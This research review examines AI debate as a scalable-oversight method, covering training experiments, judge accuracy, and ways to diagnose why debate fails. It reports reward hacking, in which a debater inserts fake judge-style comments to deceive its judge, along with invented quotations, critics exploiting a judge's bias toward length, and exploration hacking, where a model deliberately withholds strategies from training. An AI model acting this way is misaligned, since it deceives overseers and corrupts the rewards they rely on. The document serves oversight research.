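Researchers can make a debater more persuasive without training it. Khan and colleagues did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by using best-of-N sampling and having models criticise and improve their own drafts. Debate's advantage over consultancy grew as the debaters became more persuasive. But Arnesen and colleagues report that, for models at the level of GPT-4, it was unclear whether more skill raised or lowered the judge's accuracy. They also report that the judge was too ready to believe a lone consultant, which made debate look better by comparison.

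Best-of-N can only select arguments that the model already writes sometimes. If a debater states the real flaw in 2% of its drafts, a set of 16 drafts includes it 28% of the time, and the flaw gets into the debate only if the selection process picks a draft that states it. Training can make a rare argument common, but it can also make a debater forget things, whereas sampling leaves the model unchanged. Experiments with best-of-N therefore can't reveal a cycle in training, and they probably understate how thoroughly a trained debater would exploit the judge's weaknesses.

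*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can begin to exploit its judge. The model generated up to 20 solutions to each of 10 programming questions and kept the one that did best with the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the selected solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the first debater reply raised accuracy further. Selecting the best critiques and replies as well brought small gains that were not statistically significant, though with ten questions only a large effect could have been.

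### Debaters trained on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer minus the raw score for the other answer. He also trained the judge on the correct answers and, for comparison, trained a "blind" judge that saw the questions and answers but no debate.

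| Judge's training step | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy of blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the rise shows a judge learning to use debates. The debaters also improved, with later versions beating earlier ones, but Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. He suspected the models weren't capable enough for such a relation to appear. The judge also learned from correct answers, which nobody will have for the questions where debate is most needed. He proposed next training a judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task.

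A year later, Arnesen and colleagues did find that debaters' skill raised the judge's accuracy. They used the same kind of question but kept the judge fixed, using a GPT-4-Turbo model fine-tuned on human verdicts. Without fine-tuning, the model sided with a consultant 72% of the time. For the debater, they used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and first trained it to imitate transcripts by people and GPT-4.

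The researchers then trained the debater on pairs of speeches. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in that side across the debates that followed from it. The debater learned to prefer the speech with the higher reward, and it learned more when the difference in reward was larger. The researchers did this in two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions.

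In a tournament between checkpoints, the model's estimated win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% before this training to 67% after it. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or about 17 more of the 433 test questions, although the training did not reward debaters for being right. The honesty advantage therefore rose by about 8 points.

The consultant improved at its task, winning about 50% of verdicts, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

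| Protocol | What the judge saw | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, without replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. Replies added little, since verdicts were just as accurate when each debater had only one turn. Either the debaters didn't refute each other properly or the judge didn't use their refutations.

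Training changed how the debaters and consultants argued. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both with GPT-4o as judge, which had played no part in training. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but this was much less true of consultants (0.51). This is probably because the debaters learned skills that work with other judges too, while the consultants partly learned the original judge's preferences.

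In the earlier model's terms, there is little sign that the debaters got better at finding flaws. They got better at presenting evidence, which helps a true answer more than a false one because the story usually contains better evidence for the true answer. A debater could learn to present evidence from hidden stories and still be unable to find a mistake in a proof.

Another experiment in 2024 varied the debaters' skill by using different models, and it hid no information from the judge. GPT-3.5 judged debates between copies of GPT-4o on exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and law. After fine-tuning on debates, the judge was about 6 points more accurate than a version fine-tuned on the same questions without debates. Before fine-tuning, debates didn't raise its accuracy to that level. The fine-tuned judge's accuracy also rose with the debaters' strength, from GPT-3.5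 through GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o. But it had been trained on debates by GPT-4o, so it may have been best at judging debates like those. The experiment didn't include consultancy or any training of the debaters.

None of these debaters was weak enough to test the start of the 2018 curriculum. The weakest debater that Arnesen and colleagues tested lost about two thirds of its debates against other checkpoints, but it had already learned from human transcripts. If judge accuracy rose steadily and averaged 77%, it must have started between 73% and 77%, which is an honesty advantage of at least 46 points. The experiments show that training can increase an existing advantage for truth, but they can't show whether training recovers when false answers are winning.

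### Whether telling the truth pays

Judge accuracy can be a poor guide to what training will reward, as the comparison of open debate with consultancy showed. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the agent score difference instead:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability it assigns to the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so an agent does better by arguing for the truth. If the judge believes whatever the agent says, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, no matter how often the agent is right. The measure is similar to the honesty advantage but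 uses the judge's probabilities instead of win rates.

The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. They do when identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge then reads the same debate whichever side is being tested. In that case the measure provides no information beyond judge accuracy. It is more useful for comparing debate with protocols where only one agent speaks.

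Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge and five stronger agents, two of which had a calculator. Their version uses squared errors and, by their formula, equals twice the difference between the two probabilities.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | p(true) − p(false) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
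| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate gave the best results, but they were only slightly better than the judge's alone. The judge gave the true answer a probability of about 0.81 by itself and about 0.85 after a debate. Debate beat consultancy by a large margin mainly because consultants who answered the judge's questions were so good at misleading it.

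Agents that were better at persuading the judge also had a larger score difference in debate, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take as a sign that debate will keep rewarding truth as models improve. This is weak evidence because there were only five agents, and because in a debate between copies of one model, both quantities depend on how much probability the judge gives the true answer, so they tend to rise together by construction. The agents also lied only because a prompt told them to, so the results show how well truth does against lies that current models produce on request.

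A debater that argues for a false answer may believe it or may know it is false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* distinguishes these cases by asking models for their views before the debate. The researchers gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed consistent. The models then argued both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and were more persuasive when they argued for the side they believed.

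The finding could be good news for training, since it suggests that debaters are at a disadvantage when they argue against what they believe. But models often share opinions, so a debater defending its own view may often have been defending the judge's too. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of which debater argued for it, so the judge's own opinions probably mattered a lot.

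GPT-5 rated arguments against a model's beliefs as higher in quality than arguments for them, and also as citing more evidence and attacking the opponent more. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. Lying takes people less effort with practice. If the same is true of models, training them on assigned sides could remove any disadvantage liars start with, because it gives them plenty of practice.

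### A reinforcement-learning run in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed record of debaters changing over a training run. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. One copy, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The judge never changed, and neither it nor the debaters saw the correct answers.

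For comparison, the researchers trained the same model without Bob, so that Alice only had to convince the judge. They also trained it on the correct answers to estimate how well it could do with perfect rewards. Alice started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%.

| Training | Peak accuracy of Alice's answers | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
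| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods, which is only about 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed high. On questions without known answers, a designer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop there.

Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. She inserted comments written to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, she didn't develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge also remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer than it did without Bob.

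Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question, which seldom won him a majority of the votes.

The run supports the 2018 argument for matched opponents, but it also shows the problem with unequal tasks. In preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice gave no improvement over training without debate. When Bob did learn and could write critiques of any length, he soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long ones. Sharing weights did not prevent this, but limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words did, although a short limit also keeps Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

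They looked for cycles by having each debater face opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of the run and Alice for about the first 40%, after which neither clearly got better or worse, and there was no clear cycling. However, the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so the comparison could miss a very slow drift. About a quarter of Alice's answers also stayed wrong, so Bob always had real errors to practise on, whereas the feared cycle starts when hardly any errors are left.

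In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training gradually overrode the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. This is encouraging, but the judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, so training probably rewarded correct answers more often than wrong ones from the start. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, since a debater with a learned habit of deception might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

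They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Alice alone now fooled it quickly. Its verdicts declined more slowly when Bob was added, and more slowly still when Alice could also reply to Bob. With her reply, her accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate before the full judge. But Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and in the longer version Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. Good final answers therefore don't guarantee that the debaters are arguing honestly.

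These results look very different from those in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, where the critic learned to condemn everything and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of the problems in that experiment, and they suspect this is why the researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. In both experiments, Alice's counterpart became more accurate and the critic tried to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues, summarising this work in October 2026, still list preventing such exploitation as an open problem.

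### Whether training finds the honest winning argument

A training run that has levelled off may have reached the best strategy available, or it may just have stopped finding better ones. Buhl and colleagues need to rule out the second possibility in their safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe for a particular use. Their case depends on four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its overall strategy.
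- Debaters at such an equilibrium give correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
- The remaining mistakes can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

To defend the claim about training, a developer has to show that an efficient pair of debaters at equilibrium exists, that training has settled somewhere, and that it has settled near that equilibrium. Researchers could prove in theory that such a pair exists, as work on prover-estimator debate tries to do. Diminishing returns and sensible-looking outputs are evidence that training has settled. Showing that it has settled near the equilibrium is much harder.

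Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, a debater might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The safety case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards.

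A weak debater can fail to explore without intending to, because training can only reinforce what the debater tries. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing an honest winning argument for a certain kind of question. After 1,000 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that it has written one. A spurious objection that wins 30% of the time, by contrast, starts earning rewards immediately.

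Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for missed rewards. A developer could train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would gain. Best-of-N sampling from a trusted model could also give a lower bound on what more training should achieve. By similar reasoning, Radhakrishnan's debaters probably hadn't finished learning, because even after training, selecting their best arguments made them noticeably stronger.

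A developer could also freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the two hadn't been holding back. But her reward would also hardly fall if Bob were too weak to find a better reply. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap in the safety case.

In the DeepMind run, accuracy under debate levelled off 2.6 points below what the same model reached when it trained on correct answers, and Kenton and colleagues can't fully explain why. They could measure this gap only because they had the correct answers, and such a gap would be hard to notice without them.

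They did find one possible cause. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn. Bob could recognise errors, so more practice at recognising them would not have solved this problem.

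Buhl and colleagues point out that better exploration helps only if the judge rewards the right answers. On questions where false answers win more often than true ones, a debater that explores more thoroughly will learn to lie sooner.

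## Finding out whether the debaters, the judge or the protocol is at fault

If true answers win no more often than false ones in debates on a new kind of question, the debaters may be missing flaws, the judge may be ignoring good objections, or the rules may be keeping good objections from reaching the judge. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) pointed out that accuracy and win rates alone can't distinguish such causes. When results get worse on harder questions, judges may be making more random mistakes, or debaters on both sides may be pushing dubious claims because the truth no longer gives them much advantage. To tell which, researchers need arguments whose flaws they already know.

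With such arguments, the team can measure each quantity in the earlier formula, honesty advantage = d(r − s) − b.

1. Ask the debaters and the judge the questions directly, without a debate. Then ask them to mark proposed answers as right or wrong.
2. Plant known flaws in sound arguments and count how many the debaters notice and can explain. This gives d.
3. Show the judge real and spurious objections by an expert and record how often it accepts each kind. This gives r and s.
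4. Show the judge true answers and plausible false ones without anyone pointing out the flaws. The extra success of the false answers is b.
5. Rerun the debates with stronger debaters and keep everything else the same.

### Whether the debaters know more than the judge

If the debaters do no better than the judge in step 1, there is no point in going further. The team should compare how accurately the debaters and the judge mark proposed answers, since this comparison predicted where debate helped in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Their debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own but marked 76% to 91% of proposed answers correctly. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic scored 0.7 points higher than the judge in one and slightly lower in the other.

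Step 1 also shows whether the judge already knows most of the answers, in which case the experiment can't show much about debate.

### Counting the flaws that debaters find

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a good way to plant flaws. The researchers made four copies of each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They left one copy clean and put four errors in each of the others, one each in the mathematics, the numbers and the citations, and one of a general kind. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. Spreading the errors out kept each copy fairly close to a normal paper.

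The clean copies matter because a critic that flags everything will find every flaw. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) gave 12 current models a colleague's worked calculation in medical physics, which was either correct or contained one planted error. Mistral Large 3 flagged 96% of the errors, but also 67% of the correct calculations. Five models caught at least 96.7% of errors with at most 4% false alarms, whether they saw the working or only the final result.

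However, most of these errors were large. A rule that flagged results outside the usual range, without any calculation, would have caught 37% of the errors with 5% false alarms. A team should run a similar rule on its own planted flaws, because a high score means little if the flaws are easy to spot.

A model that can do a task can't necessarily find errors in other work on it, so step 1 can't replace step 2. In a follow-up test, Nusrat left out a correction for distance from the radiation source. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that omitted it. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own calculations and noticed the omission in all 20 worksheets, but when it saw only the final number, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong results. Nusrat chose this error and these models after seeing earlier results, so the test shows that such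 failures happen but not how common they are.

Models miss more flaws in research papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60.0% of 90 mistakes planted in papers about AI. It was also fairly precise, since people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a separate check of 60 papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

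A debater would probably do worse than 71%. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch those errors, or about 51 per paper, but a critic in a debate with a 150-word limit has to choose one or two objections, and d counts only the flaws the critic states. Litvak didn't check how many of GPT-5.5's other comments were correct.

Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times and found that the repeated runs caught no additional errors, although different settings might have changed this. Pooling the different systems raised the total to 93. If this holds for debate, a copy of the debater will tend to miss the same flaws as the original, and a critic from another model family may raise d more than extra samples from the same model.

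Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the flaws in a trained liar's arguments, which survive training because opponents miss them. A team should therefore ask experts to annotate some of the debaters' own false arguments. A team without experts can start with the datasets from Recchia and colleagues, which contain expert-checked solutions and errors in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

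### Flaws that a debater can't explain

A debater that doesn't point out a flaw may still have detected that something was wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured this gap between detecting a flaw and describing it. They trained models to write summaries, to say whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw, and the other used people's ratings of how severe its written critiques were.

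Choosing summaries by the model's own estimates gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that the models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques. A model could also have recognised a careless author's writing style without detecting any particular flaw. The gap depended on the task, and the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension problems.

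The same work contains an early version of the planted-flaw test. People wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The models are over four years old, so these results are weak evidence about current debaters, but the method still works.

Recchia and colleagues warned that when a model can't explain its reasons, training may push it towards the answer that is easiest to defend rather than the one most likely to be true. A team should therefore score debaters separately on whether they flag an argument as flawed and whether they name the flaw.

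Sometimes a different prompt is enough to make a model report more flaws. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports tests on pairs of problems, one solvable and one with a flaw that made it unsolvable. Three recent models each rejected between 23 and 28 of the 30 flawed problems. The researchers then retested four models with a prompt that let them answer "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three also solved fewer of the sound ones. A prompt that raises d may therefore also produce more spurious objections.

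### Testing the judge

To measure r and s, the team needs to show the judge one objection at a time. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a suitable format to compare eight language models in mathematics. A critic had to support each objection with something checkable, such as a counterexample or a faulty step, and a panel of other models voted to uphold or reject it. If the panel disagreed, people decided. Critics could also object that a question was ambiguous, and the question was removed if that objection was upheld. The same rule would help the team find mistakes in its answer key.

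For the judge test, an expert should write a real and a spurious objection to the same argument, similar in length and confidence, so that style doesn't reveal which is which. It also helps to include real objections in the debaters' own words. If the judge accepts 80% of the real objections in the expert's wording but only 40% in the debaters', the debaters are finding flaws but explaining them badly.

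To measure b, the debaters should write the most convincing false answers they can, because randomly chosen falsehoods would be too easy to reject. The judge first sees these and the true answers with no opponent. The team should then repeat the test with a spurious objection attached to every answer, because even a weak opponent usually says something. If 70% of true answers and 82% of false ones survive, b is 0.12.

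A negative b means the judge can recognise false answers without help, as it mostly could in the school mathematics test by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues.

### Matching the results to a fault

| Result | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters mark answers no better than the judge | No useful gap in ability | Use stronger debaters, or questions on which they know more |
| Debaters answer well but miss planted flaws | Debaters' flaw-finding | Train them to find flaws, or try a critic from another model family |
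| Debaters notice flaws but can't explain them | Debaters' explanations | Reward them for naming the faulty step, and allow more words |
| Debaters object to most sound arguments | Indiscriminate criticism | Train them on sound arguments too, and reward them for accepting these |
| Judge accepts real and spurious objections about equally often | Judge | Simplify its instructions, train it on expert objections, or replace it |
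| False answers survive more often than true ones when nobody names the flaw | Judge's misconceptions, or too much freedom to choose a lie | Make debaters commit to precise claims, and let honest ones show more evidence |
| Even experts can't find the flaw in a false argument | Obfuscated arguments | Use a protocol designed for them |
| Separate tests go well but full debates fail | Protocol | Change one rule at a time, with the same debaters and judge |
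| Stronger debaters don't raise the honesty advantage | Judge or protocol | Repeat the judge tests with the stronger debaters' objections |

To test the protocol, the team can put the measured values into the formula and compare the result with the honesty advantage in full debates. If the formula gives 0.20 and the debates show no advantage, good objections are being lost during the debate. The word limit may be too low, or the dishonest debater may be dodging questions. Rule changes may also help only some judges, as the collaborative rules in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* did with one pair of models.

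If no stronger debater is available for step 5, the team can give the honest debater a note describing the planted flaw. This raises d to nearly 1 without a new model. If honest debaters still lose, debaters that are better at finding flaws won't be enough to make the protocol work.

Testing a different judge takes less work, because the team can reuse saved debates. Elasky and colleagues gave their programming debates to a stronger judge. Its macro-F1 score was higher than the original judge's with consultancy (0.805, up from 0.692) but almost the same with debate (0.837, up from 0.833). Debate's advantage therefore shrank from 14 points to 3, even though the verdicts after debates were as good as before. A team that looked only at the advantage might wrongly conclude that the new judge was worse at using debates.

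The judge's instructions can also be at fault. Elasky and colleagues told their judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. The judge sometimes changed its mind and rejected a solution that both debaters had correctly accepted. In a sample of these debates, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. When the researchers removed these instructions, the original judge's score when assessing solutions without seeing any arguments rose from 0.661 to 0.746. A team should try simpler instructions before it replaces or retrains a judge.

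### A worked example

Suppose the tests give d = 0.2, r = 0.8, s = 0.3 and b = 0.12. The honesty advantage is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3) − 0.12 = −0.02, so false answers win slightly more often than true ones. The team has the resources to improve either the debaters or the judge.

- If the debaters learn to find twice as many flaws, d is 0.4 and the honesty advantage is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.08.
- If training raises the judge's r to 0.9 and lowers its s to 0.2, the honesty advantage is 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.12 = 0.02.

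Either change makes honesty the better strategy, but improving the debaters helps more, because the judge hears a real objection to only one false answer in five. If d were 0.6, the same judge training would raise the honesty advantage by 0.12 instead of 0.04.

But training the debaters can also raise s. If s rises to 0.5, the honesty advantage is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.12 = 0, so the team has to measure s and b again after training.

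### How many debates a test needs

An experiment that finds no benefit may also have been too small. To compare two win rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of debates needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For win rates of 70% and 65%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 debates per group. For 70% and 40%, it gives about 40 per group.

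Halving the difference between two win rates roughly quadruples the number of debates needed to detect it. Early in training, when debaters find few flaws, true and false answers win at similar rates, so the designer needs the largest tests when it is most important to know which is ahead. In the worked example, true answers win 70% of debates and false ones 72%, and detecting the difference would take about 8,080 debates per group. After d doubles, about 550 per group would be enough.

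Many experiments are much smaller than this. The groups in Carro and colleagues' main comparison were large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 21 percentage points or more. Elasky and colleagues needed fewer problems because they compared protocols on the same ones, and they had nearly 1,000 for each programming pairing. Even so, they said their two null results ruled out only benefits from debate larger than about 3 to 5 points.

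Some of the separate tests need far fewer trials. About a dozen objections of each kind are enough to tell an r of 0.8 from an s of 0.3, though the formula is only approximate for such small groups. With 100 planted flaws, the team can measure a d of 0.2 to within about 8 points. Measuring b takes more trials because b is a difference between two win rates. Detecting a b of 0.12 takes about 195 true answers and 195 false ones.

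If the team runs 100 trials of each kind and combines them, its estimate of the honesty advantage will have a margin of error of about 0.13. This is precise enough to detect a very weak debater or judge, but not to tell whether an advantage of −0.02 is really negative. Debates on the same question tend to end the same way, so a thousand debates on 50 questions provide much less evidence than a thousand debates on a thousand different questions.
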